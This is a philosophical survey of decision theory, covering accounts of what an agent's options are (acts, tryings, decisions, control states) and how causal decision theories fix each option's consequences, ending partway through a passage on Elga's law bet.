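Howard Sobel, the best-known defender of Modal Certainty, counted an act as an option only if the agent is certain she can do it. He stipulated that a rational agent is certain she can do something only if she can, which would satisfy Ability as well. What she can rationally be certain of then depends on the state of her body and surroundings, and it isn't clear why a rational agent could never be wrong about these.

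Very few bodily acts meet Sobel's standard. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.001 that she has just become paralysed, and gives paralysis a utility of −10,000. If we count "I raise my arms" as an option, then supposing that she raises them rules out paralysis, so the expected loss is zero. If she doesn't raise them, the expected loss is 10. She would then have a reason to raise her arms just because she doesn't want to be paralysed, which is absurd.

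This is a special case of a problem that Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, finds throughout ordinary decision-making. Suppose someone would rather go to a film than stay at home with a book, but he can only get there by bus and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The usual formula calculates the value of going to the film assuming he goes, so it leaves out the chance of a strike.

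When an agent might fail to do what he chooses, decision analysts usually describe the option as "try to go" instead of "go". In Pollock's example, a man can choose to wiggle his left index finger in ten minutes for $10 or his right one for $100, but his right finger is paralysed and may not recover in time. If he is sure that he can move the left one, he should choose to try the right one if its chance of working is above one in ten.

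However, people can't always try. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn up in an incinerator can't do anything that would count as trying to paint it red. An agent who can try now may also be unable to when the time comes. In a war game, for example, the enemy may destroy a plane before it can attack. Pollock concludes that no act is infallibly performable, because that would require both certainty of success if one tries and certainty that one can try. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, argue that anyone who tries to try to do something does try to do it. If they are right, trying meets the first requirement, but it can still fail the second, since someone who can't try to paint the block can't try to try either.

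Pollock's solution is to change how we evaluate acts. Write EV for expected value in the usual sense. His measure for an act A is

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do none of the alternatives | can try A)].

If we don't subtract the second value, we can rank the options wrongly. Suppose an agent will get $10 whatever she does. Act A would earn her $10 more, but there is only a 50% chance that she will be able to try it. Act B would earn her $1 more and is certain to be available. If we multiply the total payoffs by the chance of being able to try, A scores 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B scores 11, so B wrongly ranks higher. With Pollock's measure, A scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and B scores 1.

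Pollock proves that this ranking is the same as ranking plans of the form "try to do A if you can try to do A" by their ordinary expected values. The agent then chooses a conditional plan, which is a small step towards treating whole policies as the objects of choice. This handles failure well, but Pollock deliberately takes the list of alternatives and outcomes as given. The agent also has to supply the chances of success, and Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, argues that we lack an adequate account of what makes an ability more or less liable to fail.

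### Options as decisions

If acts can fail, perhaps an agent's options are what happens in her mind before she acts. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, defends a version of this view with the story of Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she would get across. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not fording it. He concludes that an option must be something the agent both can do and believes she can do.

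Twin Jane has exactly the same beliefs and desires as Jane but is too weak to ford the creek. If fording were an option for Jane alone, the theory could recommend different acts to the two women, and neither could tell which recommendation applied to her. Hedden therefore adds a third requirement, called supervenience, that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. To satisfy all three requirements, he identifies an agent's options with the decisions she is able to make at the time. Jane and her twin can both decide to ford the creek, and the possible outcomes of that decision include failing to get across.

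This also helps with a puzzle about how finely to divide options. Suppose a professor has an invitation to write an article. Accepting and writing it has a utility of 10, declining 0, and accepting without writing it −10, and she is 90% sure that she would never write it. If her options are "accept" and "decline", accepting has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so she should decline. If we split accepting into "accept and write" and "accept and don't write", "accept and write" has the highest utility, so she should accept. Hedden avoids the conflict by counting only the decisions the professor can make now as her options. Deciding to accept and write would probably not lead to an article, so it has a low expected utility if she can make that decision at all.

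Treating options as decisions means that the effects of deciding count too. Hedden welcomes this. He imagines someone who wants to miss church and believes that God punishes people who decide to stay home but not people who oversleep. She should take the punishment into account, however likely she is to oversleep. Pollock objects that deciding to run for Congress might upset his wife and make him feel guilty, even if running would do neither. This seems to him irrelevant to whether he should run. But if he can run only by deciding to, he can't run without those effects, so they do seem relevant.

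A more serious problem is that decisions can also be hard to make and identify. An addicted smoker may be able to say that he will stop but unable to decide to. The marksman decides to shoot at the target, but that description also fits thousands of other choices he could make. If he decides on exact forces in his joints, he doesn't know that he does. Schwarz adds that someone who decides to turn left could still be less than certain of what she has decided.

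More recently, Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* gives a qualified defence of options as acts of will. It discusses Jill, a physician who can give a patient drug A, which would relieve a minor skin complaint, or one of two other drugs. She knows that one of these two would cure him and the other would kill him, but not which is which. The usual view is that she ought to give drug A. If someone has replaced the contents of the packet marked A without her knowledge, however, she can't give drug A, so perhaps she ought to give whatever is in that packet. But the packet might be empty, or she might have a seizure before she opens it. To allow for these possibilities, we have to take her options to be something like acts of will rather than overt acts. In ordinary conversation, we ignore such remote possibilities, so it can be true to say that she ought to give drug A as long as nothing has actually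 gone wrong.

### Koon's argument that nobody would have any options

Hedden's theory requires that the decisions an agent can make depend only on her state of mind. One threat to this is a demon, of the sort Harry Frankfurt described in 1969, that watches the agent's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a certain decision. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to an agent disrupted in this way.

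Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, thinks this excuses too much. In Koon's example, a man can decide to invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel, unknown to him, would alter his brain before he could decide on the woodchipper. He buys the lottery tickets. The angel has removed only the woodchipper option, and we can still criticise him for not investing. Hedden later limited his reply to cases where a demon blocks the decision that looks best to the agent. Koon therefore replaces the angel with an imp who blocks only the decision to invest. The man would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets.

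Koon's main argument is that the ability requirement and supervenience together imply that no agent has any options, except godlike beings who could act in no time at all. For any agent at any time, there could be someone in exactly the same mental state who dies in the next instant, for example from a lightning strike. Even deciding takes time, so this duplicate can't carry out any of her apparent options, and by the ability requirement she has none. By supervenience, the original agent has the same options as her duplicate, so she has none either.

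Koon keeps the ability requirement and rejects supervenience, because a theory without the ability requirement could require people to cure cancer last Tuesday. Someone sympathetic to Hedden could instead say that mentally identical agents must have the same options only if they live long enough to decide and nobody interferes with them. This restriction blocks the argument against supervenience, but it concedes much of Koon's point, because whether an agent meets it doesn't depend on her mind alone. According to Koon, Hedden gave up the belief requirement because an agent can correctly believe that she is able to walk a tightrope across a canyon and still have good reason not to risk it.

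Koon takes an option to be a complete combination of the smallest movements an agent can consciously control, usually of single muscles or mental faculties. If she can't choose between moving her hand six micrometres and seven, these are not different options. This gives the marksman his thousands of options. On this view, physiology and the next few moments also help determine an agent's options, so she can be wrong about them. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* points out that an agent who is uncertain which acts are available may remain uncertain what she ought to do, however well she understands decision theory. The paralysis example also remains a problem, because supposing that an arm moves rules out the possibility that it won't.

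### Options as probabilities, and a robot

Jeffrey responded differently to the lack of certainty. He noticed that people rarely become certain of anything by looking. Someone who glances at a cloudy sky may only become more confident that it is cloudy, and Jeffrey developed a rule for learning that allows for this. He suggested treating choice the same way, so that an option is a set of probabilities for the things the agent might end up doing. The walker who decides to eat a berry chooses a gamble between eating a blueberry, eating a tutsan berry and a few less likely results.

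This doesn't require certainty about the act, but something has to determine which gambles are available. Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with a robot whose decision module can send a command that normally moves it to the left. Suppose its designers give it the rule that the command never works if a glass wall is in the way, and otherwise always works on a dry floor and works half the time on a slippery one. With the illustrative credences below, the robot initially has the option of moving left with probability 0.8. After it learns that the floor is probably slippery, the probability falls to 0.5.

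| | Wall | No wall, slippery | No wall, dry | Probability of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| After | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 |

The rule produces sensible answers here, but it is too rigid. If the robot's wheels wear down so that it moves on only one slippery floor in five, it should be able to learn this and correct the rule. To do so, it must represent the command separately from the movement it usually causes, but Jeffrey's gambles include only the movements and their probabilities.

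### Schwarz's control states

Schwarz proposes giving each command its own label in the robot's probability system. The label for command L is L*. When the robot chooses L*, it becomes certain of L*, and a built-in mechanism sends L. L* doesn't imply that the robot moves left, or anything else about the world. Only conditional probabilities connect it to movement, and the robot can revise these after watching what happens. If its wheels are worn, for example, it can lower its probability of moving on a slippery floor from 0.5 to 0.2. Its overall probability of moving left, given L* and the later credences in the table, is then 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.26.

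Schwarz extends this to people by replacing motor commands with control states, the inner states through which beliefs and desires direct what someone does. A control state might produce a movement, a shift of attention or a plan to visit Paris. Each control state has a label, and the labels are the agent's options. She need not be able to describe her control states or even be aware of them.

This resolves the conflict over the marksman. He can have thousands of labels without knowing anything about the forces in his joints, so his options cover everything he can do. The labels are logically independent, and he can become certain of one by choosing it without becoming certain of any fact about his body or the target. For everyday purposes, we can still write "eat a berry from the shrub" in the table, since the finer details rarely affect which option is best.

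The robot learns what tends to follow each command, but its designers supply the list of commands and build the mechanism that connects each label to the right command. For humans, the list and the mechanism would have to come from facts about the human mind and body. Schwarz says that a complete model must include the available control states, but he doesn't offer a way to find them.

Schwarz also has no full answer to the demon. Suppose an agent has good reason to turn left, but a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to do so. She still assigns a probability to the label for turning left, but she can't bring about the control state that goes with it. Schwarz tentatively restricts decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. Whether the theory applies then depends on whether there is a demon, as it does with Hedden's reply.

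The restriction may have to exclude more than actual demons. An agent who only suspects that there is a demon seems to have a reason not to decide to turn left. But the demon would attack before she could complete the decision. Supposing that she decides to turn left therefore rules out the attack, so the formula gives the danger no weight. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, deals with uncertainty about what one can decide by allowing some options to be counterfactuals, which are propositions about what would happen if something were the case, rather than acts or decisions.

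A more recent proposal gives psychology a larger role in generating the list. *Options as mentalia* (2026) holds that options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible for herself. Someone choosing a restaurant, for example, may never have heard of some of the restaurants in town, so those aren't among her options. Someone else may imagine becoming a doctor but not have it as an option, because he doesn't think a person like him could do it. This account is meant to be descriptive, and it plausibly explains how people come to consider a short list, but it doesn't guarantee Ability or Cover. An agent can wrongly think something is feasible, and the marksman has no separate representation of each way he could hold the rifle.

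The choice of options also affects the consequence function. Lewis's dependency hypotheses specify how things depend on the agent's present options, so they can't be written down until the options are fixed. Schwarz suggests restating them in terms of his labels. For the walker, one hypothesis would include the entry "if I chose this label, I would eat a blueberry", and another would have the same entry with a tutsan berry instead. A list of labels doesn't determine which entry is true.

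## What determines the consequences of each option?

Philosophers usually credit the following example to James Joyce. A driver has to park in a rough neighbourhood, where a man offers to "protect" her car for $10. She takes this as a threat to smash her windscreen, which would cost $400 to replace. If the columns of her decision table are "smashed" and "intact", her possible losses are as follows.

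| | Windscreen smashed | Windscreen intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $410 | $10 |
| Don't pay | $400 | $0 |

Not paying costs $10 less in both columns, so the simple formula Σ P(S) V(AS) favours it whatever probabilities she gives the columns. But not paying is a bad choice, because the man will probably smash the windscreen if she doesn't pay. She would do better with columns that describe how whether the windscreen is smashed depends on whether she pays. Suppose her credence is 0.9 that he will smash it only if she doesn't pay, and 0.1 that it will stay intact either way.

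| | Smashed only if unpaid (0.9) | Intact either way (0.1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Don't pay | $400 | $0 | $360 |

Now she should pay, and this remains true as long as her credence in the first column is above 2.5%, since 0.025 × $400 = $10. Nothing in the earlier table was false. The later one gives better advice because its columns already contain her judgement about what the man would do in response to each choice. (An evidential theorist would also pay, since not paying is strong evidence of a smashed windscreen, so the case doesn't favour either theory.)

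Some choices of states are even worse because they give every option the same expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis pointed out that this happens if each state contains only possibilities that the agent values equally, since all the entries in that state's column are then the same.

The simple formula is therefore partition-dependent: its results depend on how we divide the possibilities into states. As in Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can respond by restricting the states or by changing the formula, but both responses require causal information.

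### Counterfactuals about outcomes

Gibbard and Harper, following Stalnaker, did without special states. Write A □→ O for the counterfactual "if the agent took option A, outcome O would result". Their formula is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) V(O), summed over the outcomes O.

The driver has credence 0.9 that the man would smash her windscreen if she didn't pay, and credence zero that he would smash it if she did. Her expected loss is again $360 from not paying and $10 from paying.

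This works only if the causal decision theorist interprets the counterfactuals in the right way. Gallow gives the example of someone who faces a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. We can tell her, "If you had taken one box, the being would have predicted that, and you would have got $1,000,000," or "If you had taken one box, the being would still have predicted two, and you would have got nothing." Each is true on a natural reading, but a causal decision theorist needs the reading on which she would have got nothing.

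On the other reading, which is called backtracking, we infer a different past from a different choice. This can be dangerous, because someone at the edge of a cliff who knows she would never jump without a parachute could wrongly conclude that if she jumped now, she would have one.

The obvious way to exclude backtracking is to hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever it causally influences, but this requires knowing what the choice influences. In 1979 Lewis tried to avoid mentioning causes by ranking possible worlds according to their similarity to the actual one. His first priority was to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, and his second was to match the actual facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, reports the philosopher James Woodward's objections that Lewis's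 criteria give the wrong answer in some cases and are too unclear to give a definite answer in others, and that the relevant sort of similarity is easier to understand in causal terms.

Gibbard and Harper's formula also assumes that there is a fact about which outcome each option would have. Gallow uses a bet to show how this can go wrong. The bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so anyone who takes it will lose $99 or $100. But suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land, so that "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both untrue. An agent who knows this gives both a credence of zero. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero, the same as keeping the money.

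### Chances and factors outside the agent's control

Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid this problem because they can specify the chances of each option's outcomes. If the coin is fair, the expected loss on the bet is $99.50. If every option has a definite outcome, and outcomes include everything the agent cares about, Lewis's formula gives the same values as Gibbard and Harper's.

Skyrms thought that ordinary counterfactuals were too ambiguous to use without further analysis. He began with the factors that are outside the agent's influence and relevant to the results of her options. Each K in his formula is a full specification of these factors, and each C is a way that the things she may influence could turn out:

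U(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | AK) V(ACK), summed over the K's and, within each K, over the C's.

For the driver, K could be whether the man intends to smash the windscreens of people who refuse to pay, and C could be whether he smashes hers.

Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, works through a case he credits to Fisher. A smoker believes that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. He assigns a utility of 2 to enjoying a cigarette and −1,000 to cancer. With Armendt's illustrative credences, smoking has a lower evidential value (about −738) than refraining (about −260), because smoking is a sign of the gene. Skyrms's formula evaluates the two options separately for the case where he has the gene and the case where he doesn't.

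| | Has the gene | Doesn't have the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −843 | −153 |
| Refrain | −845 | −155 |

Smoking is better by about 2 in each column, so the smoker should light up whatever his credence that he has the gene. (In reality, of course, smoking does cause cancer.)

An agent can't always find her K's by listing, one at a time, the things she can't influence, because she may control a combination of things without controlling any of them individually. Gallow gives an example from quantum mechanics. An agent can send two photons towards a filter in either of two ways, one that makes their polarisations match and one that makes them opposite. Each photon has a 50% chance of getting through whichever she chooses, so she has no control over whether the first gets through, or over whether the second does. But the chance that both get through is 41% if the polarisations match and only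 9% if they are opposite.

Lewis and Skyrms also assume that there are definite chances of what would happen. Joyce doubts this. Suppose someone had one more child than they ever actually have. Joyce thinks the facts don't support any particular number for the chance that the child would become a dentist.

### Imaging

Sobel and Joyce need less than this. Their method, called imaging, starts with the agent's credences in whole possible worlds. To evaluate option A, it moves the probability of every world to the nearest world or worlds in which she takes A. Write P^A(W) for the probability that world W ends up with. Then

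U(A) = Σ P^A(W) V(W), summed over the worlds W.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, suppose that the agent initially thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two.

| Possible world | Initial credence | Imaged on one box | Imaged on both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0.5 |

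Imaging on taking one box moves a probability of 0.495 from "both boxes, empty" to "one box, empty", and 0.005 from "both boxes, full" to "one box, full". The opaque box is then full with probability 0.5, whereas ordinary conditional probability would give 0.99. The causal values are $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

Joyce's version is partition-invariant. It sums over whole worlds, so grouping them into states afterwards doesn't change the result, provided that the groups' values are also calculated from the imaged probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls partition invariance "vital", because without it an option could be best under one accurate description of a problem but not under another.

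However, something still has to determine that "one box, empty" is the nearest one-box world to "both boxes, empty". If "one box, full" were nearer, imaging would favour one-boxing. In the online discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence*, one commenter argues that the gain is only cosmetic, since a causal decision theorist has to choose a partition either openly or through the probabilities of conditionals. Given a suitable partition, we can calculate how likely each event would be if the agent took each option. The commenter suspects that we can also use these probabilities to find a partition, by collecting all the events whose probability is the same whatever the agent does and using them to define the states.

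In this reverse direction, probabilities alone are not enough. Suppose someone guesses how a fair coin has landed. Whatever she guesses, "the coin landed heads" and "my guess is right" each have a probability of one half. But the coin has already landed, so her guess determines whether she is right and has no effect on how the coin landed. The commenter is therefore right that imaging still requires causal information, which includes more than how probable each event would be under each option. Imaging does have a substantive advantage, though, because it can be used where there are no definite chances.

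### Interventions on a causal graph

None of these formulas specifies where an agent should get her credences in counterfactuals. Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, complains that Gibbard and Harper assume the probabilities of counterfactuals are "given in advance" and don't explain how they relate to the probabilities of ordinary propositions. Pearl, a computer scientist, would derive the probabilities of counterfactuals from a causal graph, a diagram without loops that has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences.

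Stern uses one of Pearl's examples to illustrate interventions, which cut a variable's links to its causes and set its value. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals to two executioners. Each fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot would kill the prisoner. If we see the first executioner fire, we can infer that the court gave the order and that the second fired too. But suppose we make the first executioner fire by means unrelated to the captain. In the graph, we delete the arrow from the captain to that executioner. We can still infer that the prisoner dies, but we learn nothing about the court or the second executioner.

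The expected utility of an option a is then

U(a) = Σ P(c | do(a)) u(c), summed over the outcomes c,

where do(a) is the intervention that makes the agent take a. To calculate P(c | do(a)), we first write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. We then drop the factor for the agent's choice, set her choice to a, and leave the other factors alone. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition influences both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box. When we intervene on her choice, the probability that the box is full stays the same, so she should take both boxes.

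This answers Pearl's complaint, because the probabilities of counterfactuals now follow from ordinary conditional probabilities and a graph. But the graph is itself an input. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that the do-operator is defined only for probability distributions that come with a causal graph. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise states that causal decision theory requires a model that supports interventions.

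We also can't always infer the graph from the probabilities. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, point out that the joint probability of two variables a and t can be written as either P(a | t)P(t) or P(t | a)P(a). The first fits an arrow from t to a, and the second fits an arrow from a to t.

This makes a large difference in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that we keep all the probabilities of choices and predictions the same but draw an arrow from the choice to the prediction. The intervention formula now gives the same values as the evidential one, so it favours taking one box. Two people can therefore agree completely about how often each choice goes with each prediction and still get opposite advice because they have drawn different graphs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolfgang Spohn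 has even proposed a graph, which separates the decision from its execution, on which he argues that causal decision theory recommends one-boxing. (Someone also has to decide which variable the agent sets.)

So we still have to supply causal information as an input, now in the form of a graph. A graph is still an improvement on a list of counterfactual probabilities. In the firing squad example, we can work out the effects of setting any variable from five arrows and a rule for each variable, whereas a list would need a separate entry for each case. Data can also rule out some graphs, because researchers who use them usually assume that each variable is probabilistically independent of everything it doesn't influence, given its direct causes. However, a correlation between two variables, on its own, fits an arrow in either direction.

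Pearl describes a graph as the only thing we need to add to an agent's ordinary beliefs to get a causal account of counterfactuals, but his theory also includes assumptions about what persists. Suppose a robot in a dark room believes that the light switch is normal, so pushing it up would turn on the light. It then discovers that the switch is already up. It should conclude that the switch works in reverse and push it down. But this makes sense only if the switch will still work in reverse when the robot pushes it. Pearl therefore treats properties as likely to stay the same unless something causes them to change.

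Evaluating counterfactuals by interventions also gives them an unusual logic. Suppose the captain signalled, both executioners fired and the prisoner died. The claim "if the first executioner had fired, then if the captain hadn't signalled, the prisoner would have died" is true on this approach, because the intervention makes the first executioner fire whether or not the captain signals. The first executioner did fire, but it is false that the prisoner would have died if the captain hadn't signalled, since neither executioner would then have fired. Rachael Briggs showed that inferences of this form can fail, though they are valid in Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories. Stern responds by proposing a different general theory of counterfactuals. The problem arises only when one counterfactual contains another, so it doesn't affect the calculation for a single choice. But it does mean that interventions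 are not just a convenient way to calculate Lewis's counterfactuals.

### Counterfactual or causal?

If most of these formulas depend on what would happen if the agent chose a given option, it may be misleading to call the theory causal. In 2023 Brian Hedden argued that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and is better. Gallow replies that counterfactual decision theory is a version of causal decision theory, and by far the most popular one.

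In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one away and break the window instead. Your throw would then cause the window to break, but throwing takes some effort and the window will break anyway, so you shouldn't bother. Hedden accepts that every existing version of causal decision theory gives the right advice here. He objects that this advice conflicts with the idea behind the theory, which is to judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

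Gallow answers that "cause" can refer to two relations. Token causation holds between particular events, such as your throw and the breaking of the window. It matters for responsibility, so if you threw the rock you would have to pay for the window. Causal influence is a matter of whether one thing makes a difference to another. Whether you throw doesn't influence whether the window breaks, so you have no control over that. Gallow argues that causal decision theory has always been about influence and control, although its founders sometimes wrote carelessly. Lewis, for instance, began his 1981 paper with the idea of doing what "will most tend to cause good results".

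In another of Hedden's cases, you can go for a walk before dinner or stay at home. You care only about whether you walk and whether dinner includes cake or jello, which your choice can't affect. Hedden worries that causal decision theory would ignore the value of the walk, since a walk doesn't cause itself. Gallow replies that the outcomes in Lewis's formula include the act. Suppose that a walk followed by cake has a utility of 4, either one without the other has a utility of 2, and staying at home and getting jello has a utility of 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, walking has an expected utility of 3 and staying at home has an expected utility of 1. (Hedden's remaining case is a bet about whether the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe determine your choice, which depends on what one holds fixed.)

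Gallow seems right that the two theories differ mainly in name. Hedden prefers the formula that Gibbard and Harper used, and he calls his objection to Joyce only terminological. He does disagree with Lewis and Skyrms about whether there are definite chances of what would happen in cases where there is no definite outcome. The window case is useful whichever name we prefer. It shows that a complete record of which events would cause which isn't the right consequence function, because an agent needs to know what her choice would make a difference to.

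Dorothy Edgington has instead formulated the theory in directly causal terms. This avoids choosing between readings of a counterfactual, but it requires specifying which causal relation the theory uses. A theory that used token causation could recommend throwing the rock. Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce all tried to leave room for different analyses of influence, which Gallow thinks is one reason they kept the word "causal".

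### Agents who are unsure of the causal structure

People often don't know which causal graph is correct. The natural solution is to calculate an option's expected utility on each graph and then average the results, weighting each graph by the agent's credence in it. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues give this formula:

U(a) = Σ P(g) Σ P_g(c | do(a)) u(c), summed over the graphs g and, within each graph, over the outcomes c.

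Each graph, with its probabilities, works as one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Armendt had already suggested something similar for Skyrms's theory. If the smoker isn't sure the gene story is true, he can include the competing causal stories in his K's. Suppose he has credence q that smoking itself raises his chance of cancer by 10 percentage points, lowering his expected utility by 100, and credence 1 − q that it is harmless. Since he gains 2 from the cigarette either way, its expected benefit is 2 − 100q, and he should refrain if q is above 2%.

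Averaging lets an agent be wrong or unsure about a great deal, but it still depends on several assumptions. Someone has to supply the list of candidate graphs. Armendt's smoker briefly considers whether aliens might be running cancer experiments on smokers, and the formula gives this possibility no weight unless one of his graphs includes it. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues also assume that each graph includes every cause of its variables, and that an intervention doesn't change how the rest of the system works.

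They also add an axiom that choosing an option is the same as intervening on a variable in the true causal model. This is a substantial assumption. The formula applies the do-operator within every graph, so an agent can be uncertain about what her choice influences, but not about whether to treat that choice as an intervention.

The weights raise the dispute between causal and evidential theorists again. Suppose that people who choose to smoke tend to live in places where the local tobacco is harmless. Choosing to smoke would then be evidence for one graph over another. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues weight the graphs by P(g), as a causal theorist should, and not by P(g | a). Uncertainty about causal structure therefore doesn't provide a neutral way to choose between the two theories. (*Subjective Causality* (2024) instead derives a causal model from the agent's preferences over interventions.)

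### Does decision theory need a theory of causation?

Some critics think decision theory shouldn't depend on causal notions at all. Positivists have objected that nobody can define causation in terms of what we can observe. Ellery Eells made a more practical objection to Skyrms's theory. To find suitable K's, an agent has to understand what it means for something to be outside her influence and causally relevant to an outcome. Eells thought this was too much to ask, even in a theory of ideal rationality. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), Armendt describes the charge as "undesirable dependence" on an adequate theory of causal independence and relevance.

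Armendt answers that suitable K's can be identified from the agent's conditional preferences, which are preferences under a hypothesis. For example, someone may strongly want medical insurance on the hypothesis that he is in hospital, but not want to be in hospital on the hypothesis that he has insurance. This shows that a conditional preference isn't just a preference for two things to be true together.

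Under his test, K is suitable if an agent who supposes that K is true would want each of her options just as much after also supposing that she takes it. (He has a similar condition for the descriptions of outcomes.) If the smoker supposes nothing about the gene, supposing that he smokes makes smoking less attractive to him, because it suggests that he has the gene. Once he supposes that he has the gene, or that he doesn't, also supposing that he smokes makes no difference, so "gene" and "no gene" pass the test.

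The driver's original columns fail this test. If she hypothesises that her windscreen will end up smashed, she will suspect that she isn't going to pay, and she will think that paying would have saved the windscreen for $10. If she adds the hypothesis that she does pay, she is left with a smashed windscreen as well, at a total cost of $410. Paying now looks much worse, so "smashed" isn't a suitable K.

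This is a good answer to Eells's objection. The driver doesn't need a definition of influence, or even the concept, as long as her preferences respond to what she thinks paying would do. Most people can manage this. But whether her preferences pass the test depends on her causal beliefs. If she thought the man would smash the windscreen whether or not she paid, her preferences would be different and "smashed" could pass. Armendt accepts that finding the right K's is an empirical matter for each agent, and he thinks such preferences often, though not always, result from beliefs about causes.

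Armendt's test therefore shows how an agent can use her causal beliefs without having a theory of causation, but it doesn't provide those beliefs or explain what would make them true. This matters little in the driver's case, since any plausible account of causation would imply that paying can protect the windscreen. But when accounts disagree about what an agent can influence, two agents who each pass the test could have different K's and get different advice.

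## What should be held fixed if the agent's act is determined by the past?

Suppose the world is deterministic, so the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time together entail everything that ever happens. At noon a woman could raise her hand, but she keeps it down. To work out what would have followed if she had raised it, we have to imagine a world in which she does. No possible world combines our laws, our past and her raised hand, so we have to change either the past or the laws, and the consequence function can depend on which we change.

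Determinism is awkward for causal decision theorists, who hold fixed whatever the agent can't influence. Schwarz notes in *Decision-making under determinism* that this includes other people's past actions and the laws of nature.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes the two usual answers. Lewis held the past fixed, so the world we should imagine matches ours until just before noon, when a small "miracle", a local violation of our laws, allows the woman's hand to go up. Cian Dorr and others hold the laws fixed instead, so the past has to differ all the way back, though perhaps only very slightly. In most decisions this makes no practical difference, since an umbrella, for example, would keep someone dry on either account, but Arif Ahmed devised bets in which it does matter.

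### Ahmed's bets

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed offers Suzie two bets. She believes that she is free to take either one, and that a past cause already determines which one she takes. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. So it seems clear that she should take Bet 2. Kment observes that taking Bet 1 is rather like betting that you aren't taking that bet. But Suzie can't influence what happened yesterday. If she holds P fixed and gives it a credence of p, Bet 1 has an expected value of 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 has an expected value of p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars. Bet 1 is ahead by $9 whatever p is, just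 as two-boxing is always ahead by $1,000.

Ahmed's other case is about laws. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) describe a scientist who must end a paper by endorsing or denying a deterministic system of laws, L. She cares only about writing the truth, and she is almost certain of L. Suppose her credence in L is 0.98, and she thinks that if L is true, she is equally likely to endorse or deny it. Suppose she also thinks that if L is false, it would be false whichever she did. With Lewis's miracles, her prospects are as follows.

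| Actual situation | Credence | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 0.49 | right | right, because a miracle would make L false |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.49 | wrong, because a miracle would make L false | wrong |
| L is false | 0.02 | wrong | right |

The expected utility is 0.49 for endorsing L and 0.51 for denying it. She should therefore deny a theory that she is 98% sure is true, which is absurd.

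Holding the laws fixed instead of the past solves both problems. If L is true, the scientist would be right to endorse it, whatever she actually writes. Suzie's past would have been different if she had chosen differently, so P would always match her choice. But Kment shows that a small change to Suzie's bet recreates her problem. Ahmed's P concerns what the actual laws imply together with yesterday's state, whatever that state might have been. Kment's version concerns what yesterday's actual state implies together with the laws, whatever those might have been. If we hold the laws fixed, Kment's proposition does not vary with her choice, and Bet 1 again comes out $9 better.

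### Elga's pair of problems

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) gives a simple proof that seems to show that no other supposition rule, even one not yet proposed, would handle all these cases. The proof covers every theory that values an option by averaging over the possible worlds in which the agent takes it, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that she does. This includes the theories of Jeffrey, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce.

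Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is more likely true than false. In the law bet, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down.

| Law bet | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 1 | 0 |
| Keep hand down | 0 | 1 |

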